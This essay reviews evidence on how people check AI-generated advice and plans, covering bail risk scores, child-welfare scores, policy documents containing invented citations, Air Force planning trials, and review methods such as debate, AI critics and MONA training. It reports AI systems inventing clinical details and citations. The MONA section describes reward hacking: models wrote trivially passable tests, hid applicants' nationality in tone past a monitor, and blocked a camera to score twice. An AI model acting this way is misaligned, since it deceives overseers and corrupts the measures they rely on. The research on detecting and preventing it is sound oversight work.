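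In the AMIE study, doctors consistently corrected details the AI had made up, according to the researchers. The conversation was on the same screen, so the doctors could check what the patient had said. Omissions were a bigger problem. In an automated count, AMIE's care plans covered only 38.5 per cent of the next steps the scenarios called for, although the human groups did slightly worse. When a plan leaves out a test, the doctor has no sentence to check against the conversation and has to think of the test herself.

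The timing of the check also affected whether clinicians acted on what they saw. Penda first considered checking each plan when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the treatment, and taking it back was awkward. An earlier check let clinicians change their minds before they had told anyone.

No check at Penda could account for facts missing from the record. A green rating could also falsely reassure clinicians that their plans were sound. The panel found a treatment error in a third of the visits where AI Consult's final rating for treatment was green.

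## What has happened when public officials act on AI recommendations?

Clinicians mostly check advice about one patient at a time. Some public officials also consider advice about one person at a time, as when a judge sees a risk score before deciding on bail. Others put AI-generated text into policy documents or use AI to draft plans for military operations.

A risk score is the furthest from a full plan, because it supports one decision about one person and the official already knows the options. A policy document has a goal and dozens of proposed measures, often with a forecast, but usually leaves open who will do what and when. A military "course of action" is the closest to a full plan, because it is a sequence of steps towards a commander's goal, though staff still have a lot of work to do before anyone can carry it out. The evidence is best for risk scores, the least plan-like of the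 three, which researchers have studied in thousands of real decisions. The public knows about AI in policy documents mostly from scandals, and the military figures come from short experiments that the US Air Force ran and described itself.

### Risk scores in a bail court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses criminal history and age to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with local considerations into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

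Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues tested the PSA in a randomised trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases in the order they came in, which made it practically random whether the judge received the PSA. The judge could accept, change or ignore the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The percentages in the table are calculated from that paper's counts.

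| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bond, where the PSA recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges' decisions matched the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations about 70 per cent of the time when the judges hadn't seen them. Showing judges the recommendations raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Judges used cash bail about as often either way, though for a slightly different set of people.

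It is hard to tell whether these changes were improvements, because nobody learns how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom the same unknown number, K, would stay out of trouble if released. Judges without the PSA give signature bonds to 600 of those K people and demand unnecessary cash bail from the other K − 600. Judges with the PSA give signature bonds to 610 and demand unnecessary cash bail from K − 610. The second group has ten fewer unnecessary bail decisions, whatever K is. Mistakes in the other direction are visible, because the person released misses court or commits a crime.

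Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges made wrong decisions at about the same rate with the PSA as without it. They also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. No group in the trial did this, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits, but these were narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes than judges about missed court dates and violent crime. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model they tested in place of the judge also did worse than the judges.

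The measure treats cash bail as the strict option, although some people pay it and go free, and it leaves out other things the law asks judges to consider, such as a person's ties to the community. The trial showed judges the PSA in some cases but not in others, so what they learned from it may have affected their decisions in the cases without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the measured effect changes if the court assigns cases to judges differently.

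A second randomised trial, in Utah, supplied the data for *Triage Score* (2026), which proposes a counterfactual score as an alternative to the ordinary risk score. The counterfactual score depends on what would happen under each decision the judge could make. This is closer to what a plan needs, because having to pay bail may not improve a high-risk person's behaviour.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

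In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using public records to predict whether a child will be taken from home or become the subject of another call. If a child's predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation mandatory, but the worker could still decide against it with a supervisor's approval.

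A technical fault then fed the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of the recorded values, so some workers saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done, using data on 11,802 calls.

Workers chose to investigate 66 per cent of all the calls marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They therefore overrode 43 per cent of the wrong marks and somewhat under 34 per cent of the correct ones, which is a modest difference. Some of the overrides of correct marks were probably right too, because a worker might know that the county had just investigated the same family.

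Scores that were too low caused less trouble. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, hotline workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15 per cent of the others. The hotline workers had therefore often noticed a need that the displayed score understated.

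A wrong score in this study is one that differs from what the software should have calculated. Most of the differences were small. A correctly calculated score could still be badly wrong about a child, and De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't measure how often workers caught that kind of mistake.

The county investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it introduced the tool. But the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18 to 21 per cent, and the share connected to a case already open rose from 19 to 23 per cent. Decisions may well have improved, but this compares two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else could explain the increases.

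Judges who saw the PSA departed from it in about a quarter of cases, and hotline workers departed from about a third of the mandatory marks. Neither rate alone shows how well they reviewed the recommendations. In Dane County, judges would have made more mistakes if they had always followed the PSA. In Allegheny County, workers departed more often when the mark was wrong, which came to light only because somebody could recalculate the scores.

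### A staffing plan with invented sources

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year plan for staffing its health system, which the consulting firm Deloitte had produced for about 1.6 million Canadian dollars. The 526-page plan made more than 100 recommendations and included forecasts for 21 occupations. The health authority was soon using it as a "blueprint" for hiring, the local broadcaster VOCM reported.

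The problem became public in November, when the local news site The Independent published its investigation, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*. At least four of the research papers that Deloitte cited did not appear to exist. Deloitte cited one to support the claim that financial incentives for health workers save money in the long run. Martha MacLeod, listed as an author, told the reporter that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Deloitte cited another to show that recruiting locally is usually cheapest. Gail Tomblin Murphy, listed as an author of that paper, said that it did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named on it.

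A third citation, for the claim that respiratory therapists were under more stress during the pandemic, linked to an unrelated article. Hardly anyone would dispute that claim, and readers have little reason to look up a source for something they already believe.

Deloitte accepted that the citations were wrong but said that AI had not written the report. In a statement that CTV News published, it said it had used AI "to support a small number of research citations" and stood by its recommendations. Even if consultants wrote the plan with only some help from AI, as Deloitte says, the case is informative about review because a government had paid for the plan, accepted it and begun to use it.

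In the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's press release, *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025), the health minister and the head of the health authority both praised the plan. The release mentions no independent check of the sources or forecasts. Officials also presented Deloitte's forecasting tool to the Premier's Table, which oversaw the province's health reforms, according to NL Health Services' *Building a stronger health workforce* (2025).

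After the investigation, the government told Deloitte to check the rest of the citations itself, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. The government also changed its purchasing rules, so companies bidding for government work must now declare how they intend to use AI, and the province can audit that use. The 2023 contract with Deloitte had no terms about AI. In March 2026 the government was still considering whether to seek compensation, according to CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

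The province's accounting watchdog opened an investigation but found that it had no jurisdiction, because it regulates Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, and the government had hired Deloitte Inc., the consulting company. Brake also obtained emails showing that government staff had consulted Deloitte about their reply to the press (*Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, 2026). The health department said it had only asked Deloitte to confirm the timeline of the citation review.

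This was the province's second such case in three months. In September, Radio-Canada found at least 15 citations to non-existent sources in a ten-year education plan. Its authors said the errors had probably entered the text after they gave their draft to the government, and a statement from the education department seemed to confirm this, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. If so, the people who were supposed to check and finish the document added the false sources.

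### A withdrawn policy and faster rules

South Africa had a similar case in 2026, involving a draft policy on AI. *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (Nozulela, 2026) reported that the Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March and 1 April, and that the government published it for public comment on 10 April. The news outlet News24 then found that several of the draft's journal sources were fictitious, according to ITWeb. The government withdrew the draft on 26 April.

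At least 10 per cent of the academic references in South Africa's draft AI policy were invented, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), which also noted that the draft had called for "vigilant human oversight". Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes a statement that the most plausible explanation was the inclusion of AI-generated citations. The Cabinet had approved the draft twice despite the invented references. Ministers presumably discussed what the policy should do and assumed that somebody else had checked the references.

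Some officials want AI to do much more of the drafting. ProPublica reported that staff of the US Department of Transportation heard at a presentation in December 2025 that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* quotes an official who said a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it.

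Mistakes matter more in a regulation than in a draft policy because regulations are binding. Writing and revising a complex rule can take months, and people spend some of that time finding problems. If an AI drafts the rule in 20 minutes but proper review takes as long as before, review will take up nearly all of the time, and managers will be tempted to shorten it. Justin Ubert, an official in the department's transit agency, said at a panel that many people already see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down.

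### Why a bad assumption is harder to find

A journalist can check whether a cited paper exists without knowing how many nurses the province needs or understanding the rest of the document. A search or an email to one of the listed authors will usually settle it. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim takes more work, because somebody has to read it.

An assumption in a forecast gives a reviewer much less to work with. Take an invented hospital system that has 1,000 nurses and hires 60 a year. If 6 per cent of its nurses leave each year, the number stays at 1,000. If 8 per cent leave, the number after t years is

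750 + 250 × 0.92^t

which gives 980 after one year and about 859 after ten. A planner who assumed 6 per cent when the true rate was 8 would leave the system 141 nurses short after a decade. In the first year it would be short by only 20, which managers could easily put down to a bad winter. Both rates are plausible, and a reviewer who suspected the lower one would need the staff records and some idea of whether past departures were unusual.

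On the day the Deloitte plan was released, the nurses' union president, Yvette Coffey, objected to the use of outdated data and asked whether claims of improvement rested on 2022 numbers and assumptions from the 1990s, VOCM reported. The opposition also raised the age of the data. These objections led to an argument between politicians. The new purchasing rules came in response to four false citations. The union had also been calling for a full review of staffing, and in June the government commissioned Deloitte to carry one out for nursing.

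The health department says the false citations did not affect the forecasting model, which it regards as the most valuable part of the work. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the model is right. And if Deloitte can remove a source and leave the recommendation unchanged, the recommendation must have rested on something else. Chris Bruce, the resident whose complaint led to the watchdog's investigation, argued in The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report* that researchers should begin with the literature and draw conclusions from it. He called using AI to add citations a backwards way to do research.

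A town that finds an invented study in its heatwave plan should check the rest of the plan more carefully, since the mistake suggests that nobody read the sources. But a plan with perfect references could still be wrong about how many calls will go unanswered.

### AI planning in the US Air Force

In 2025, the Air Force directly tested the quality of operational plans in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams built planning tools in a short time, and the Air Force compared the results with the work of military staff, but nobody carried out the plans.

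Accounts of the second experiment differ. The table compares what Major General Robert Claude told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), with the Air Force's own article, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

| | Claude's account | Official article |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write detailed courses of action | Choose the best available weapon system for an identified target |
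| Speed of the AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Recommendations in under 10 seconds |
| Comparison with staff | Staff produced 3 options in about 16 minutes | AI produced 30 times more options |
| Quality | Not all options were viable | Accuracy was on par with staff |

Claude's figures imply that the AI tools produced options about 400 times as fast, so the official factor of 30 must measure something else or be an average across different tools. Both statements about quality can be true, because staff may have made as many mistakes as the software did, but they give very different impressions. Claude said that the AI's errors were subtle, such as overlooking how weather affects equipment, and that people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

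The official article also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, though a single change would have raised this above 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be faulty, and a person who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to read them all. In practice, staff would look only at a few near the top of the list, so the software's ranking would determine which options they saw.

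In the third experiment, staff took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable. The best AI tool took under a minute, and 97 per cent of its courses of action were viable, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, qualified this result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given staff unfamiliar problems and put them under pressure. Most of the staff were trained in air operations, but the problems also involved other services. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and had about 20 pages of new material to absorb.

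The 97 per cent figure also comes from one tool, whose developers had tidied the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing so that the software could use it. Comparing the best of several tools with typical staff favours the software. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for developing a plan that people can execute.

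Neither experiment produced a published figure for how often the officers caught faulty options. They might be good at spotting faults even if they couldn't write good options quickly, since checking a plan can be easier than making one. But a reviewer whose own plans for an unfamiliar problem fail half the time may also miss the flaws in someone else's. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's output "about 80% solutions" and said this had increased her trust, but the officers' ability to find the remaining flaws matters more than their trust in the tool.

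### When oversight excuses the tool

Claude's remedy for faulty plans was to have a person check them, and many governments have adopted the same remedy as policy. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require. In his view, the policies make matters worse by giving officials a false sense of security and legitimising flawed tools, since an agency can answer any objection to a tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green would require agencies to show, before they use a tool, that it is appropriate and that their form of oversight works.

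The results from Dane County support part of this argument. The judges did not follow the PSA blindly, and they made fewer mistakes than it would have made alone. But having the PSA did not measurably improve the court's accuracy. Judges can always overrule the PSA, but that does not give the court a reason to use it.

In Allegheny County, workers corrected many wrong scores without discovering the fault that caused them. When people correct a tool's mistakes without reporting them, a faulty tool can stay in use longer than it should. This tool showed workers only the score, not the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if they had seen the data, but might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

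In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how that person can take the blame for a failure even if they had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The air traffic controller at Überlingen, alone at two workstations with reduced radar, is the kind of person she had in mind.

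A hotline worker faces a similar risk of blame. If she overrides a mandatory mark and a child is later hurt, the records will show that she overrode it and which supervisor agreed. Following a wrong mark puts a family through a needless investigation, but she can say that the system required it. Fear of blame could therefore push her to accept the tool's advice, although workers in Allegheny County evidently overrode it often.

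The Newfoundland case fits Elish's idea less well, because no junior official took the blame for the citations. Deloitte said it was fully responsible for the quality of its work, but nine months after the discovery the province had announced no refund and the watchdog had dropped its investigation. When many people handle a document, they may also all avoid serious consequences for its errors.

### Article 14 and its delay

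Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to make human oversight more than a formality. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of some regulated products, as well as systems for sensitive uses in eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. At least two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

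Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This partly answers Green's criticism. But these rules, like the American test for clinical software, are mainly about what reviewers are able to do, and they set no minimum catch rate.

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes the delay and argues that the Act's approach to oversight suits conventional AI better than agents that act largely on their own. By that reasoning, the approach should suit AI systems that make plans for people to carry out. But the Act exempts purely military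 systems, so it would not cover tools like those in DASH. A heatwave planner may not count as high-risk, because the listed public services mostly involve decisions about individuals, such as who qualifies for a benefit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues are more hopeful about human review than Green. They argue that officials can guard against a tool's mistakes if the organisation gives them the means, and they suggest why this happened in Allegheny County. Workers there had heard the call itself and had the time and access to check the original records, so they didn't depend on the score for their information. They had learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and they could overrule it, though they sometimes needed a supervisor's agreement. The researchers could not test which of these conditions mattered most. They also wondered whether workers who start after the tool's introduction would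 do as well, since they will never have worked without a score.

The people who might have stopped the flawed policy documents each lacked something on this list. South Africa's ministers had the authority to reject the draft, but a Cabinet meeting leaves little time to check references. The nurses' union knew about staffing on the wards but had no power to hold back Deloitte's plan. Article 26 covers competence, training and authority, but it covers time only if time counts as support. An official who receives a 526-page plan the week before its release could meet every stated requirement without having read it.

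## Which methods make plan checking more reliable?

An official who has time to read a 526-page plan still needs a way to find what is wrong with it. A formal validator can't check the heatwave plan, so its reviewer has to rely on other methods. Each works against only some failures, and most take up her time.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

A planner can easily explain why it chose the library as a cooling centre, but *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. Someone who gets only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

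Most AI explanations instead describe what influenced the answer, such as the factors that carried the most weight. A reviewer may find these factors sensible even when the answer is wrong. The library may be central and popular, as the planner says, but that doesn't help if its air conditioning is broken.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments to find out when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in five tasks where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, and no better in 21 where it didn't. In the other three, the pair did better even though the explanation didn't allow verification, but seeing only the AI's answer and its confidence helped just as much.

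This pattern fits the argument well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. One of the five successes, a 2022 experiment in which people questioned a chatbot about difficult multiple-choice problems, also looks weaker now. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

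*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) supports the argument with an experiment on fact-checking. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. But in one of the studies by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

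Fok and Weld also consider the problem of finding the nearest of a maze's three exits. Drawing the shortest route to one exit doesn't settle which is nearest, but they expect that drawing the shortest routes to all three would. A heatwave planner could list the capacity, backup power and walking distance of the library, the school and the church hall, with a source for each figure. The head of public health could then check the comparison, but she still wouldn't see any building the planner had left out.

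### Thinking before seeing the advice

An explanation helps only if people study it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means making people think at the moment they decide. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

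The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| AI suggestion with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on them. Across all meals, forcing made no real difference. Judging from the averages, it lowered accuracy from roughly 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, so people probably rejected some good suggestions too. Forcing could still be worthwhile for a heatwave plan, because accepting a fatal mistake is worse than questioning a sound step.

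People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on the AI. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement ingredient, the forcing designs clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. The participants were online workers choosing food, so officials may respond differently.

Recchia and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had half of 192 participants read arguments for both possible answers before questioning GPT-4. Reading the arguments improved accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

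Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and that long use of automation erodes the skills they need for oversight. They recommend deliberate pauses, practices that preserve people's skills, and rotating reviewers. They draw on earlier research and did not test these measures.

Before opening the draft, the head of public health could spend ten minutes writing down who is most likely to die in a heatwave, and when. If she writes "people in top-floor flats, at night", she will probably notice when she reads the plan that the cooling centres close at six. This is one of the few methods that can reveal an omission, because she starts from her own list instead of the planner's text.

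### AI critics

The town could also have a second AI system look for faults. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst found 30 errors. Together, the systems found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing.

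Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may describe real faults in the original papers, but a person would have to read them all to find out.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that in this study GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism, compared with 48.2 per cent for the top-rated human review. However, its individual criticisms were less often correct. One of the scientists said that the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, while human reviewers made points that could come only from years of experience.

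### Debate

When a critic objects to a plan, the reviewer may not know whether the objection is right. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people, using scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 made three short arguments for a true statement, and another copy made three for a false one. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

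Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the judges did only slightly better than chance. In another experiment, a single AI adviser argued for either the right or the wrong answer, and accuracy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not raise accuracy further, so a town with three reviewers should collect their votes before they talk.

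Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debate, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people.

Debate may also become less effective as the systems under review improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests in which debate did best of several oversight methods, but all of them succeeded less often against stronger systems.

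In these trials, people chose between two statements. To use debate on a heatwave plan, the town would have to pick out claims that are either true or false, such as "four nurses can make all the necessary visits on a bad day". The debaters would not raise a problem that neither of them knew about.

### Mistakes that planner and critic share

A critic helps most if its mistakes differ from the planner's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the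 same trend.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes weaken a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

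All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. A larger panel with the same correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes (1/φ). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that a panel of ten models was worth 3.51 independent judges, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

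Litvak's pooled systems nevertheless did much better than the best single one, because Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, whereas Kohli used a majority vote, which discards any error that only one judge notices. A reviewer should therefore read the objections from several different models instead of counting how many approve the plan. She will catch more flaws, but also see more false alarms.

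Even a good critic may miss faults in a similar planner's drafts, because the faults that remain are the ones the planner didn't notice. If both systems learned from guidance that treats afternoon heat as the main danger, neither may question the six o'clock closing time. Separating the planner from its critics, as Drexler proposed, doesn't solve this. Radiotherapy clinics get more from their separate checks because each one examines something different. The town could also get different checks by showing the draft to a caretaker, a night nurse and an older resident. They know things that no AI system has read, though getting their comments would take longer.

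### Training without credit for later payoffs

Reviewers would have fewer tricks to catch if training didn't reward planners for using them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to stop AI systems that act in several steps from learning early actions that secretly set up a later reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the step with the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

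r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA replaces all the later rewards with an overseer's forecast, A, of how useful the current step will be:

r₁ + A

Suppose a heatwave planner first tidies the register of residents and then organises the telephone calls. Its reward for the second step is the share of people on the register who answer. With the full register, 480 of 600 people answer, or 80 per cent. If the planner deletes the names of 80 people who never answer, the share rises to 480 of 520, or 92 per cent.

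1. The overseer looks at the tidied register and doesn't notice the deletions. She scores the step 0.5, as she would have scored the full register.
2. Ordinary training, with γ equal to 1, gives the full register 0.5 + 0.80 = 1.30 and the shortened one 0.5 + 0.92 = 1.42. The planner learns to delete people.
3. MONA gives both versions 0.5, so the planner gains nothing by deleting anyone.
4. If the planner adds missing residents and the overseer expects this to help, she gives a higher score. The planner then learns to do that.

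The overseer never has to detect the trick. It brings no reward because she didn't forecast any benefit from it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

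In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the new text. The researchers had built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the model's score. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitoring system did not detect this. With MONA, the model did not do this and scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

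The third setting was a simple game where a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice, but with MONA it scored once, as intended.

The overseer's forecast must not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers based approval in the loan setting on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the trained model started signaling nationality again, because this improved those decisions.

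This requirement conflicts with the recommendation by Balepur and colleagues to train planners on how well people do with their plans. Training on results can correct people's forecasts of which plans will work, which have been poor, but it also rewards the planner for anything that improves the measurement, including tampering with it. MONA removes that reward but relies on those forecasts. A planner trained with MONA also won't learn excellent steps whose value its overseers can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant.

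MONA doesn't prevent tricks within a single step, and a planner can still gain by persuading the overseer that a step is useful. A heatwave plan written all at once would count as one step, so the planner would have to submit the register, the calls and the water supply separately, in parts small enough for the overseer to judge. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

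### Carrying out a plan in stages

People's forecasts matter less if the town can test them before relying on them. In this version of the heatwave plan, each step has a prediction, a small trial and a rule for stopping, and the steps that are easiest to undo come first.

| Step | Prediction | Trial | Stop and revise if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone residents | 90% answer within two calls | Call 60 residents in May | Fewer than 50 answer |
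| Open the library | It stays below 26 °C with 80 people inside | Hold an event there on a warm day in June | It gets hotter than 26 °C |
| Hand out water | One delivery lasts a day at each point | Run one point for a day | The water runs out early |
| Sign a water contract for the summer | Deliveries arrive within 24 hours | Place one small order | The delivery is late |

The prediction about calls matters because a nurse has to visit anyone who doesn't answer. If 90 per cent of the 600 residents answer, four nurses can manage the 60 daily visits if each makes 15. If only 70 per cent answer, there will be 180 visits a day.

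A larger trial tells these cases apart more reliably. Suppose the town calls 20 people and revises the plan if fewer than 16 answer. It would catch the problem about 76 per cent of the time if the true share were 70 per cent, and would wrongly stop a sound plan about 4 per cent of the time. With 60 calls and the rule in the table, those figures would be about 99 per cent and 3 per cent.

The town should write down the prediction and the stopping rule before the trial and name the person who will apply it. Otherwise, staff who want to go ahead can easily decide that 45 answers out of 60 is good enough.

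Trials are less useful for rare harms. If none of the 60 residents comes to harm, the true rate could still be almost 5 per cent. Residents may also behave differently in May than during a heatwave, and steps that work separately may fail together if they need the same staff. Trials take weeks, so the town can't run them if it receives the plan three days before the heat. They are also unlikely to reveal hidden steering.

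### Looking for patterns across many plans

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which often uses data collected over days or weeks. Some steering is visible only in such data. Suppose two water suppliers are equally good, and a neutral planner recommends each half the time, but another planner recommends the first 55 per cent of the time. A reviewer who reads the second planner's plans one at a time would find nothing to object to, because each plan is defensible on its own.

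An auditor could compare a group of plans from each planner. The number of plans needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For shares of 50 and 55 per cent, n is about 1,560. It falls to about 385 if the biased planner recommends the first supplier 60 per cent of the time, and to about 90 at 70 per cent.

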